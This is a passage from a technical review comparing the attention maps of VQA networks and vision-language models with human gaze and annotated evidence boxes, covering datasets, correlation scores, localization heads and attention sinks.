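The saliency model could hardly score above zero under this control, because its maps nearly coincide with the middle of the image and the control keeps only human maps that avoid the middle. The fall in the networks' scores is more informative. Three of the four maps lost about three quarters of their correlation or more, and only the map for the whole question stayed clearly ahead of the others. The standard errors also roughly tripled. If the scores varied about as much as before, only around a ninth of the questions were left, so the second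 column covers a small and unusual sample.

Despite the low scores, human maps could be predicted from the picture and the question. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes a network that learned from VQA-HAT to produce human-like maps. Its maps reached a correlation of 0.668 with the human ones, which is higher than the agreement between two people. The 2016 networks had learned to answer questions without learning where people would sharpen the picture.

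### Necessary or only sufficient

Das and colleagues themselves questioned whether the networks should have learned to attend where people do. Their accuracy test shows that the regions the workers sharpened are more or less sufficient for answering. Any larger region that contains them would also be sufficient, so a network that spreads its attention more widely than the workers did can score lower without having missed any evidence.

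Since the smallest sufficient region has no clear definition in pixels, the researchers asked which semantic units would work better, and left the question open. Objects are one candidate, but a picture may contain two objects that support the same answer. If the question is whether it is raining, and the picture shows both umbrellas and a wet road, either is enough without the other. One worker may sharpen the umbrellas and another the road. The attention of a network that relies on the road will then not match the region the first worker sharpened, even though the network has made no mistake.

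The instructions and the pay both encouraged workers to sharpen little of each picture, so the maps probably mark little more than the regions needed to answer the question. The accuracy test could not confirm this, because the researchers did not blur the chosen regions, leave the rest of the picture sharp and see whether people then failed. A low correlation with VQA-HAT therefore shows that a network weighted the picture differently from the workers, but not that it used the wrong evidence.

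### Networks with no attention to read

Some VQA networks of the time had no attention mechanism, so researchers compared their attribution maps with VQA-HAT instead. Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for one such network on the 1,374 validation questions and found a correlation of 0.136 with the human attention maps. They considered this surprisingly good for a network that had never been trained on which region goes with which answer.

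Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, had already tested what appears to be the same network on the same questions, using two other methods. Occlusion on a 16-by-16 grid gave maps that correlated with the human ones at 0.173. Guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient of the answer back to the pixels and blocks negative values on the way, gave maps that correlated at 0.292.

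One network produced scores from 0.136 to 0.292 depending on the method, a much wider range than the 0.246 to 0.264 across different networks' attention maps. Its top score was also higher than any of theirs, although it had no attention mechanism. Guided backpropagation agreed best with people, even though occlusion measures effects on the answer more directly. Guided backpropagation produces sharp images that emphasise the edges of objects. People also tend to sharpen objects and leave blank background alone, so some of the agreement may have little to do with the question. None of the three figures is corrected for centre bias, and all are well below the central blob's score of 0.458.

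Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar numbers. *Align before Fuse* (2021), which introduced a later transformer network, reports a correlation of 0.205 between the network's Grad-CAM maps and VQA-HAT. It describes this as high and takes it as a sign that the network looks at appropriate regions. Das and colleagues had taken 0.26 as a sign that networks were not looking where people look. Correlations of this size are well above chance and well below human agreement, so the conclusion depends on which of the two they are compared with. The maps for the 2021 network are also computed from the correct answer rather than the network's own answer. They show which regions supported the correct answer, and when the network was wrong, these may differ from the regions that led to its mistake.

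### Eye tracking with right and wrong answers

In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) objected that workers who sharpen an image already have the answer, so the regions they mark may not match the attention of someone still working it out. They also pointed out that most VQA studies assume people's answers are right. Their dataset, AiR-D, was the first to contain eye movements recorded during VQA, and it includes each participant's own answer.

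Twenty people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker and answered 1,422 questions about 987 images. The questions came from GQA, a dataset in which software generates questions from a list of each image's objects and their relations. The researchers kept only questions whose relevant objects covered at most 4% of the image, so that people had to search. Participants read each question for as long as they needed, saw the image for three seconds and then answered. They were right 77.6% of the time. For 934 questions, some participants were right and others wrong, so the researchers could build separate gaze maps from the correct and incorrect trials.

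They scored these maps against the objects that each step of the reasoning requires. For example, to answer whether a girl in jeans has a bag to her left, a person has to find the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. Their score, AiR-E, is NSS computed inside an object's box. If a step needs one group of objects, they use the score of the best-scoring box. If it needs several groups, they average over the groups.

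*Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis and added a held-out set of 406 questions on 319 further images. The table gives its AiR-E scores for three kinds of step: reading off an attribute such as colour, connecting objects through a relation, and comparing objects. One of the two networks distributes its attention over boxes proposed by an object detector, and the other over the cells of a grid.

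| Map | Read attribute | Relate | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 4.17 | 3.58 | 2.72 |
| People who answered incorrectly | 2.03 | 2.38 | 1.86 |
| Network with object boxes | 3.24 | 2.24 | 1.20 |
| Network with a grid | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.11 |

People who answered correctly had looked more at the relevant objects, and this held for all eight kinds of step in the study. Centre bias does not explain the difference, because the overall distributions of fixations in correct and incorrect trials were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. The number of fixations per trial was also similar, at 10.1 and 10.3. Some of the gap could still be an artefact, because wrong answers were rarer and so fewer people contributed to a typical "incorrect" map. A map from fewer people is patchier, which raises its standard deviation and lowers its AiR-E even if each person looked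 at the relevant objects just as much.

The large gap between the two networks is partly due to their design. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, attention that can only fall on detected objects will tend to land in boxes that annotators drew around objects.

Across questions, people's attention accuracy correlated positively with correct answers for every kind of step, from 0.05 when filtering objects by an attribute to 0.33 when comparing them. Even a correlation of 0.33 explains only about a ninth of the variation in how often people were right. For the network with a grid, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.24, so its attention map was a poor guide to whether it would answer correctly.

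This kind of correlation could arise just because the questions that are easier to answer also have relevant regions that are easier to find. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the attention directly as well. They took a trained network that attends to object boxes and replaced its attention weights with random ones, which lowered its accuracy by 7.39 percentage points. Placing the weights on the annotated objects instead raised it by 8.00 points. Even with random weights, the network still gave most of its correct answers. The researchers give several reasons why a network can be right with misplaced attention. It may guess from what is common in the training data, or it may attend to the wrong object and find the same attribute there, as when a question is about one boy without glasses and the network attends to another boy without glasses. Well-placed attention did not guarantee a correct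 answer either, because the network still had to recognise what was in the box.

People who answered incorrectly had less consistent gaze than people who answered correctly. In pairs of networks, however, the attention maps were more alike when both networks were wrong. One pair's maps correlated at 0.698 on questions that both got wrong and 0.610 on questions that both got right. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that conspicuous but irrelevant objects mislead different networks in the same way.

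The same study had gaze data on at least two questions for 299 pictures, and the maps for two different questions about the same picture correlated at 0.709, so most of the pattern came from the picture. The correlation fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third, as people moved on to what their own question required. Gaze was also much closer to the centre in the first second, partly because every trial started there. A network that ignored the question could therefore match human gaze rather well. Human gaze on the same picture under a different question would be a fairer baseline than a central blob.

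### Gaze on the question as well as the picture

Early VQA networks computed attention over the words of the question as well as over the image. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read questions and viewed images. The dataset covers 3,990 question-image pairs, with three people for each pair. The researchers chose questions that were easy for people but hard for machines, and balanced them across 12 types of reasoning. Participants saw the question first and then the image, with no time limit on either.

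To check that the gaze maps contained the evidence, the researchers masked 300 pictures to show only the regions people had looked at. Two new participants answered 62.4% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the whole pictures. Like the test for VQA-HAT, this shows that the regions were sufficient, but not whether they were necessary.

Sood and colleagues compared the gaze data with five networks that had won or come second in the VQA Challenge between 2017 and 2020. They trained each network 12 times from different random starting points and averaged the results of the best nine runs. Four networks used object boxes, and the fifth, a version of MCAN, used a grid.

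They averaged the agreement for each network and also fitted a regression to individual questions, to see whether a network was more often right when its attention was more human-like. The last two columns of the table give the regression's t-values, with signs adjusted so that a positive value means more agreement went with better answers. A t-value reflects how certain an association is and is a poor guide to its size.

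| Network | Accuracy (%) | Agreement on image | Agreement on text | t, image | t, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24 | 0.509 | −0.059 | 8.32 | 4.60 |
| MCAN, boxes | 67.24 | 0.602 | −0.042 | −0.21 | 5.50 |
| Pythia | 66.00 | 0.584 | 0.251 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| BAN | 65.91 | 0.582 | −0.132 | 3.62 | 2.20 |
| MFB | 65.06 | 0.530 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 3.32 |

In 2016, Das and colleagues found that the more accurate of their two networks also agreed slightly better with people. This pattern held among the four networks with object boxes, but the most accurate network overall, which used a grid, had the lowest agreement on the image. Its score of 0.509 is not far above the 0.473 that a map of a single central fixation scored against individual people's gaze. Whether a network used boxes or a grid evidently affected its agreement with people independently of its accuracy.

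In the regression, agreement with human attention on the text was associated with correct answers in all five networks, but agreement on the image was in only three. Pythia's place among those three is doubtful because its value of 1.83 passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. The grid version of MCAN had the lowest average agreement on the image but the strongest association between that agreement and correct answers. Both results can hold because a network whose attention generally differs from people's can still do better on the questions where it differs less.

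Sood and colleagues conclude that making attention to the text more human-like would improve the networks. Their data do not establish this, because they changed nothing in the networks and only observed which questions the networks answered well. A short question with one obvious key word, for example, leaves both people and networks little choice about where to attend, and it may also be easier to answer. The extraction method could also partly explain why the two MCAN networks showed near-zero agreement with people on text. MCAN is a transformer, and the researchers could not tell how the weights in its transformer layers related to the original input, so they read the weights of the final layer, which condenses the words into a single vector. By that point the words have exchanged information, so a weight on one word may stand for several.

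### Mouse or eye

Sood and colleagues also compared their gaze maps with VQA-HAT on the questions the two datasets share, and found a rank correlation of 0.612. The correlation was 0.769 between gaze maps from two people in their study, and 0.710 between gaze maps from their study and AiR-D. At first sight, VQA-HAT's sharpening method is a clearly worse substitute for eye tracking than a second eye-tracking study.

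However, much of the shortfall may be variation between workers. Two people's sharpening maps correlate at 0.623, about as closely as a sharpening map correlates with gaze (0.612). If both methods recorded the same underlying pattern and the maps varied only because of differences between individuals, the expected correlation between the methods would be $\sqrt{0.623 \times 0.769} \approx 0.69$, not far above the observed value. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of questions and centre bias inflates all of them.

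Mouse tracking also differs systematically from eye tracking. Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Saliency Revisited*, compared the two methods on 700 photographs that people viewed without a question. Data from 90 mouse users predicted gaze less well than data from 15 people with eye trackers. The two methods ranked types of content similarly overall, but eyes went more to faces and text, and the mouse more to things that one could touch or taste. Agreement was worst in the background, which is a concern for VQA because a question may well be about something there.

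In *BubbleView*, Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017) had people click on a blurred image with a mouse to reveal small circles of it. They found that the method worked best for defined tasks, such as describing what a chart shows. They note that choosing where to click is slower than moving the eyes, and that clicks record what people consciously decide to examine, so they call the result an importance map.

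Sharpening therefore misses quick glances, objects that a person considers and rejects, and evidence that is already visible in the blur. People can tell the colour of a large blue sky without sharpening it, so a network that attends to the sky for that question could score badly against VQA-HAT. Eye tracking records the glances, but it cannot distinguish the one that supplied the answer from the others. It also misses what people see only in their peripheral vision, which might include the sky in this example.

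## Multimodal language models against human gaze

The VQA networks of 2016 to 2020 differed in many ways, so it was hard to tell why one matched human attention better than another. Christian and colleagues therefore trained four image-captioning models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the encoder and the decoder. The encoder, which turns the image into vectors, was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder, which writes the caption, was either a Transformer, as in current VLMs, or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from one word to the next. All four models computed attention over a 14-by-14 grid.

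### Four captioning models and 49 people

Participants viewed 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the description task, 22 participants described the scene. In the social task, the other 27 chose someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to, such as a red truck. The models learned the description task from about 414,000 captions and the social task from 3,299 captions by 17 other people.

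The researchers averaged each model's attention over the words of its caption and computed its rank correlation with each participant's gaze. The table gives the results as a percentage of the human ceiling, which is the average correlation between two participants. The last two columns control for centre bias.

| Map | Social (%) | Description (%) | Social, centre removed (%) | Description, centre removed (%) |
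|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, Transformer | 74 | 60 | 54 | 48 |
| Vision transformer, Transformer | 57 | 47 | 52 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |
| GBVS saliency model | 76 | 92 | 20 | 21 |
| Strength of edges | 67 | 80 | 53 | 66 |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74 | 94 | −2 | −3 |
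| Outlines of all people in the photograph | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |

Models with an LSTM decoder reached 81 to 89% of the ceiling, compared with 47 to 74% for models with a Transformer decoder. The choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variance in agreement as the choice of encoder. LSTM decoders also did better on five other scores, and they still did better after the researchers blurred each map by the amount that suited it best. The scoring favored the Transformer decoders, because the researchers scored whichever of each one's 32 heads best matched gaze, whereas an LSTM decoder has only one map. The two kinds of decoder also differ in size and depth, so the attention mechanism may not explain the whole difference.

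### High agreement without human-like attention

The LSTM maps matched gaze best, but they were almost flat. Christian and colleagues measured spread by entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of attention on patch $i$:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} p_i \ln p_i$$

The quantity $196^H$ is the effective number of patches a map covers. Human gaze covered about 18 patches in the social task and 26 in the description task. The Transformer maps covered 91 to 148, and the LSTM maps covered about 195 of the 196.

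Rank correlation cannot detect this difference, and neither can four of the five other scores, because they either use only the order of the values or rescale each map first. The fifth measures how much two distributions overlap. The LSTM maps scored best on it too, probably because a flat map scores higher than one with peaks in the wrong places.

By a rough estimate, the LSTM maps changed with the task almost as much as human gaze did, and the Transformer maps changed far more. Maps of the same photograph under the two tasks correlated at 0.75 and 0.77 for the LSTM models, 0.34 and 0.35 for the Transformer models, and 0.66 for people. Noise lowers the human figure, because it compares the average gaze of two different groups and the averages depend partly on who happened to be in each group. The standard formula for the reliability of an average, applied to the agreement between individuals,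 gives about 0.91 for one group and 0.88 for the other. Dividing 0.66 by the square root of their product corrects for the noise and gives about 0.74.

Two maps made without a captioning model did better than all four trained models. In the description task, a map of the average gaze on the other 199 photographs reached 94% of the ceiling. In the social task, a map outlining every person in the photograph reached 98%, although it does not show whom a participant chose or what that person was attending to.

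To remove centre bias, the researchers used partial correlation, which measures what two maps share beyond what a third map predicts. For a model's map $M$, human gaze $G$ and the central map $C$, it is

$$\rho_{MG\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{MG}-\rho_{MC}\,\rho_{GC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MC}^2)(1-\rho_{GC}^2)}}$$

For example, the convolutional model with an LSTM decoder correlated at 0.222 with gaze in the description task and at about 0.55 with the central map. The central map correlated at 0.233 with gaze. From these values, the formula gives a corrected correlation of about 0.12, close to the 0.109 that the researchers obtained by averaging over individual photographs. About half of this model's agreement with gaze therefore came from favouring the centre. GBVS, which marks places that stand out from the rest of an image, lost far more of its agreement because its maps were nearly identical to the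 central map. All four trained models still agreed with gaze after the correction, so they responded to the content of individual photographs.

### One head out of 784

Christian and colleagues tested two general-purpose VLMs, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, without further training. Molmo's map matched gaze about as well as the best captioning model's did, and clearly better once centre bias was removed. Molmo is roughly 100 times larger than that model. Qwen3.5 did worse, especially in the description task. Its map had 8 by 8 cells per image, compared with 28 by 28 for Molmo, so lower resolution may explain part of the gap.

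Molmo's maps also correlated more strongly with a simple edge map (0.46) than any other model's did. The edge map alone reached 80% of the ceiling in the description task, so edges explain some of Molmo's agreement with human gaze. They don't explain all of it, because Molmo still scored well above the edge map after the correction for centre bias.

Both scores come from the single head that matched gaze best, out of 784 in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. The researchers estimate that picking the best head without cross-validation would have raised the correlations by at most 0.003, so the agreement is not due to chance. Molmo's score shows that one of its heads has weights that resemble human gaze, but the other 783 may do something quite different. The procedure also does not test whether the caption depended on the chosen head.

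The models ranked differently when Christian and colleagues used the attention maps to predict the brain responses of eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs in a scanner. The decoder had mattered most for gaze, but only the encoder had a reliable overall effect on how well the maps predicted brain responses. The maps predicted responses worst in parietal cortex, the region that neuroscientists most associate with directing attention in space. This result might change if the models' and participants' tasks matched better, since the participants had kept their eyes on the centre of each image during a memory task.

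### Searching and memorising

People look at different parts of a kitchen when they search for a bottle than when they memorise the room. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* uses 4,887 photographs to test whether attention in Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 26B also changes with the task. Ten people had searched the photographs for a named object, and ten others had studied them for a memory test. Each model received both tasks. The baseline is human gaze on the same photograph during the other task.

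The study makes two maps for each model. The first takes the decoder's attention weights for the word that names the target, or for the word "remember", and subtracts the average weights for the rest of the prompt. The second uses coordinates that the model writes for places to examine. The table gives each map's correlation with the gaze of people who had the same task, then with the gaze of people who had the other task.

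| Model | Target in photograph? | Model's task | Attention: same / other task | Written points: same / other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Yes | Search | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.15 |
| Qwen | Yes | Memorise | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Qwen | No | Search | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.19 |
| Qwen | No | Memorise | 0.42 / 0.29 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Gemma | Yes | Search | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.70 / 0.16 |
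| Gemma | Yes | Memorise | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.43 / 0.31 |
| Gemma | No | Search | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.22 |
| Gemma | No | Memorise | 0.13 / −0.01 | 0.42 / 0.27 |

Every map agreed better with people who had the same task, so both models' attention shifts with the goal. High agreement when the target is present shows little more than an ability to find the object, since people also look straight at it. Photographs without the target are more informative, because a model then needs some idea of where a bottle might be. In those photographs, agreement with searchers fell to 0.21 and 0.15 for attention but stayed at 0.45 and 0.40 for the written points. Knowledge of where a bottle is likely to be was therefore much easier to find in the models' text than in these attention weights.

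The attention results also depend on the choice of decoder layers. The researcher used 54 other photographs to choose the layers that best matched human fixations. For memorising, no broad range of layers matched, so each map for that task comes from a single layer.

The order of the written points matched the order of human fixations barely better than a random shuffle of the same points did. This is weak evidence of a different search strategy, because the prompt asked for places ranked by likelihood, not in order of viewing. Qwen's written reasoning often listed places where the object might have been only after stating that it was absent, so those lists record plausible locations rather than the steps of a search.

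### Attribution maps against gaze

In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) had 30 licensed drivers watch two-second clips from 100 driving videos and predict whether an accident would follow, and gave VLMs the same task. For the open models, they computed attribution maps by multiplying each pixel's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. These maps are too patchy to compare with gaze pixel by pixel, so Ryu and Wallraven ranked seven types of region, such as vehicles, people and road surface, by how much attention each received relative to its area.

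The drivers' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed accidents and false alarms, rose from 0.46 in the earliest clips to 0.88 in the last. The best open model, InternVL-3, rose only from 0.43 to 0.56. Its ranking of regions agreed with the drivers' less than the drivers agreed with each other, but this gap stayed about the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the growing difference in accuracy. Agreement with drivers also poorly predicted which videos the models got right. It was significantly higher for those videos in only one of six conditions, normal driving with a prompt that pointed the model to important regions.

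Ryu and Wallraven suggest that the model matches people when their attention is stable but not when it shifts. This is still a hypothesis, because it is based on four clips they selected by how well the model agreed with drivers.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a smaller comparison in *HumanVQA*, a study of human baselines. They recorded the gaze of 20 people by webcam and used 90 of the study's questions. They mapped what the models relied on by repeatedly hiding random parts of each image and recording how the score of the correct answer changed. Their comparison measured how widely the gaze maps and model maps spread, but not whether the two overlapped.

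In Kang and colleagues' examples, people's gaze was more concentrated when they had read the question first. Maps from VLMs, which process the image and question together, were likewise more concentrated than maps from dual encoders, which process the two separately and pick the closest match. This difference between model types did not hold up across 11 models. Two Qwen models had the most concentrated maps, and the other nine showed no ordering by type. Kang and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. It is also limited because two maps can be equally concentrated on different objects.

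Using GLIMPSE, Shen obtained a rank correlation of 0.250 with the 2016 sharpening maps. An earlier study had reported −0.20 on the same human data and concluded that VLMs diverge from people. Shen argues that the models had only "been viewed through the wrong lens". However, the two studies used different models and perhaps different questions, so the difference in their results does not show the effect of the method alone. Shen's 0.250 is also no higher than the scores of the 2016 networks and well below the central blob's 0.458, so the dispute is about whether agreement is weak or negative.

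Low agreement can also occur when the model uses good evidence. Asked what type of court a tennis player was on, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered clay, and its map marked the orange surface and the lines, whereas people had marked the player. Asked which way a boat was going, it again answered correctly, but its map marked the oars and the splash while people marked the hull. People may not have needed to sharpen the court, because its colour is visible even in a blurred picture.

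### Asking a model to predict gaze

Researchers cannot read attention weights in closed models such as GPT-4o, but they can ask the model where people would look. For *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), Wang and Vallejo recorded the gaze of ten students viewing 33 images of streets, corridors and public spaces for ten seconds each. They then prompted four models to act as experts on visual saliency and return 20 to 25 weighted points for each image, and blurred each set of points into a map.

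| Model | Pearson correlation | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.571 | 1.131 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o | 0.515 | 0.988 | 0.806 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.514 | 1.006 | 0.821 |
| Claude | 0.425 | 0.827 | 0.779 |

These scores measure knowledge about human gaze. A model can map where people look in a photograph without giving those places much weight when it answers an ordinary question. Some of the knowledge also came from the prompt, which included instructions to give high weights to faces, vehicles, hazards and text, and to apply a mild centre bias.

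Wang and Vallejo interpret the agreement as consistent with a human tendency to notice threats, which GPT-4o may have absorbed from its training data. Their experiment cannot show this, because the prompt named hazards as a priority. They also report no score for a central blob. Bylinskii and colleagues found that such a blob scored an AUC of 0.78 and an NSS of 0.92 on a different set of photographs, so the models may have matched human gaze little better than a blob would.

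The written points in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* are better evidence because they changed with the task, but they are also predictions in text. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) describes a VLM trained to predict sequences of human fixations. In visual search, it predicted fixations about as well for targets missing from its training data, such as bottles and chairs, as for those it had trained on. The researchers attribute this to the VLM's general knowledge of objects.

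A third approach, used by Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, is to remove one object at a time from a photograph and have a VLM describe each edited version. The more the description changes, the more important the object is rated. This requires neither access to the model's weights nor asking the model about gaze. Wen and colleagues also had people describe the same edited photographs. GPT-5.4's descriptions and people's descriptions gave the same most important object in 63% of 307 photographs. Two groups of people agreed on that object in 73%, and DeepGaze IIE, a model trained on human fixations, agreed with people in 46%.

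The objects that mattered most to the VLMs' descriptions also drew human gaze. On two eye-tracking datasets, people looked at them for about as long as at the objects that DeepGaze IIE ranked first, with no detectable difference. The method can miss evidence that several objects share. Removing the cake from a birthday party changes the description little if the candles and party hats remain, so each of these objects looks unimportant.

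### Whether gaze is the right standard

People can take in a lot without moving their eyes. Kang and colleagues showed images for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, and had people choose between two answers. Those who had read the question first were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 81.0% with unlimited viewing time. Since guessing gives 50%, they kept about 60% of their advantage over chance. Some of that remaining advantage may come from the wording of the answers, because models that received no image scored up to 60%. A gaze map of such a trial would show a single fixation, wherever the evidence was.

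Eye movements helped people use the question. Reading it in advance added 5.2 percentage points with unlimited viewing time but only 1.8 at 80 milliseconds. However, people also move their eyes to explore the image, which can distort comparisons with models. Christian and colleagues suggest that their flat LSTM maps may have scored well because maps covering most of the image also cover the places people glance at while exploring.

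People also differ in where they look, and how much they differ depends on the task. The gaze of two participants in the study by Christian and colleagues correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27, while Ryu and Wallraven report correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 between drivers' gaze maps. The studies use different formulas and smooth the data differently, and moving traffic probably gives viewers less choice about where to look. Reaching 80% of the human ceiling in one study is therefore not equivalent to reaching 80% in the other.

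A more direct test is to remove the regions that people marked and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. Shen deleted image patches in the order given by different maps and tracked Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its original answer, scaled so that 1 is its confidence with the full image and 0 its confidence with a blurred one. Over the first 30% of patches, confidence averaged 0.59 with the human maps, 0.62 with GLIMPSE, 0.72 with raw attention and 0.90 with attention rollout. Deleting the regions people had marked therefore lowered confidence at least as much as deleting the regions ranked highest by any of the model's own maps. The model depended heavily on the regions that people used, although the best of its maps correlated with theirs at only 0.25.

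## Attention against annotated evidence boxes, by layer and head

Gaze shows where a person looked while answering a question. An annotated region is more direct evidence of where a model should look, because someone has decided which part of the picture holds the evidence. With thousands of annotated images, researchers can also score every head in every layer separately to find where in the model attention matches the annotated regions.

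### How annotators and software mark evidence

For their dataset VQA-X, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018, *Multimodal Explanations*) showed online workers an image, a question and its answer, and asked them to outline the objects or regions that best justified the answer. Hudson and Manning (2019) built GQA's questions from object lists that already include boxes for the objects a question and its answer refer to, so they didn't need people to mark the evidence. GQA's grounding score is the share of a model's attention that falls on those regions. It assumes that the evidence is exactly the set of objects a question refers to.

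Newer datasets are larger and rely even more on software. In *Visual CoT* (2024), Shao, Qian and colleagues assembled about 438,000 questions from existing datasets, each with a box around the image region that matters for the answer. They derived many of the boxes from existing object annotations and from detected text. Zhang and colleagues made boxes for TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, by matching each answer to text in the image. A box made this way contains the answer but not the clues that lead to it, such as the red door when a question asks about the sign above it.

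Some questions can't be answered from a single region. To count the players in a picture, a model needs to find all of them and rule out anyone else. An annotator can box every player, but a map that marks only one would still get a perfect score if the score is the share of attention inside the boxes. If the question is whether the picture shows a kitchen, the evidence is spread over the whole image, and every map gets a perfect score against a box that covers the whole image. If the question is whether there is a dog and there isn't one, an annotator has nothing to box. Datasets of evidence boxes therefore favour questions about one visible thing, and high agreement on them may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

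### Three heads out of a thousand

A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one object, such as "third banana from the right". Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, gave such phrases to ten VLMs and measured the attention weights from the last token of the phrase to the image. The map from LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy when averaged over heads and layers, but a few individual heads consistently highlighted the correct object across images. The researchers call these localization heads.

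They selected these heads without using any boxes. They first computed how much attention each head gives to the image as a whole, averaged over 1,000 phrases, and discarded heads below a threshold (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B). Most heads fell below it. They then measured how compact each remaining map was. They marked the cells above the map's mean, grouped touching cells into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_N$, and computed the spatial entropy

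$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{\sum_{m}|C_m|}$$

where $|C_k|$ is the number of cells in cluster $k$. A single cluster has an entropy of 0, two clusters of nine cells and one cell have 0.33, and ten isolated cells have 2.30. For each phrase, the researchers listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy. The three heads that made the list most often became the model's localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top two are both in layer 14 of 32.

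Neither criterion takes the object into account, and a head that always attended to one sink would also produce a compact cluster. But the attention of heads that were selected more often also overlapped more with the object's true outline (rank correlation above 0.7 in every model), which is evidence that the selected heads follow the text.

To test how well the maps alone locate the object, Kang and colleagues smoothed the three maps, added them up, applied a threshold and drew a rectangle around what remained. They counted the rectangle as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box was at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard collection of referring expressions, LLaVA-1.5-13B was correct for 87.2% of phrases. Shikra-13B, which builds on the same language model but was trained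 to write boxes, reached 87.8%. The other nine models scored between 73.2% and 86.5%, and the best earlier method that needed no training scored 65.0%.

Choosing the three most compact maps separately for each image, instead of using the same heads for all images, lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 67.4%. Ignoring how much attention a head gave to the image lowered it to 31.3%, and ignoring compactness lowered it to 23.9%. In a related test, in which a separate segmentation model turned the rectangle into an outline, adding the fourth- and fifth-ranked heads to the top three lowered the average score over the ten models from 67.1 to 58.9.

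These results show that the object's location can be read from a few heads, even in models not trained to point to objects, but not that the models use those heads to answer. RefCOCO is also an easy case for agreement between attention and annotated boxes, because its phrases describe the object to be found, while a question may require the model to work out which object matters.

### Sinks in the image

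In one photograph, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention peaked on the same irrelevant patches for the word "knife" as for "cup". In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced such attention sinks to the tokens' hidden states, the vectors that represent them inside the decoder. A few particular entries in a sink's hidden state are enormous, and the same entries are enormous for the token that opens every text, a well-known sink in language models.

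This gives a test for sinks that does not depend on anyone's view of what is relevant. For a hidden state $x$ with $n$ entries and a set $D$ of suspicious entries, the researchers compute

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}}$$

and treat the token as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $D$ contains entries 1415 and 2533. These are the same two entries as in the text-only language model from which LLaVA was built, so image sinks are probably inherited from it. They appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

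Most sink tokens lie in the background, but so do most image tokens. In one set of photographs, 90.5% of sink tokens were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. The remaining sinks lie on objects, where their high attention weights could be mistaken for agreement with an annotator's box.

The share of image attention that goes to sinks varies from head to head. Kang and colleagues measure this with the non-sink ratio, the share of a head's image attention that does not go to sinks. They call a head image-centric if this ratio is at least 0.8 for general questions or 0.5 for hallucination tests. Even in these heads, up to a fifth or a half of the image attention, respectively, may therefore go to sinks.

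When the researchers blocked text tokens from attending to the sinks, performance hardly changed, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. This is because a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. The researchers found that the product of the two was much smaller in size for sinks than for other image tokens.

They then moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including text sinks, to the other image tokens in proportion to those tokens' existing weights. They did this only in image-centric heads. For example, if a head gives 0.40 to sinks, 0.05 to the evidence, 0.15 to the rest of the image and 0.40 to ordinary text, the procedure moves 0.24. The evidence rises to 0.11 and the rest of the image to 0.33. Total attention to non-sink image tokens therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.44, but the evidence still receives a quarter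 of it.

The gains were mostly modest. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, and Qwen2-VL-7B from 64.5% to 64.7%. When the researchers applied the procedure to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. This result is hard to reconcile with their description of sink attention as surplus. A head's weights must add up to one, so when a head has nothing to contribute, its weights may need to fall on tokens where they do no harm, and moving them to real content would add noise.

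### When an average hides the object

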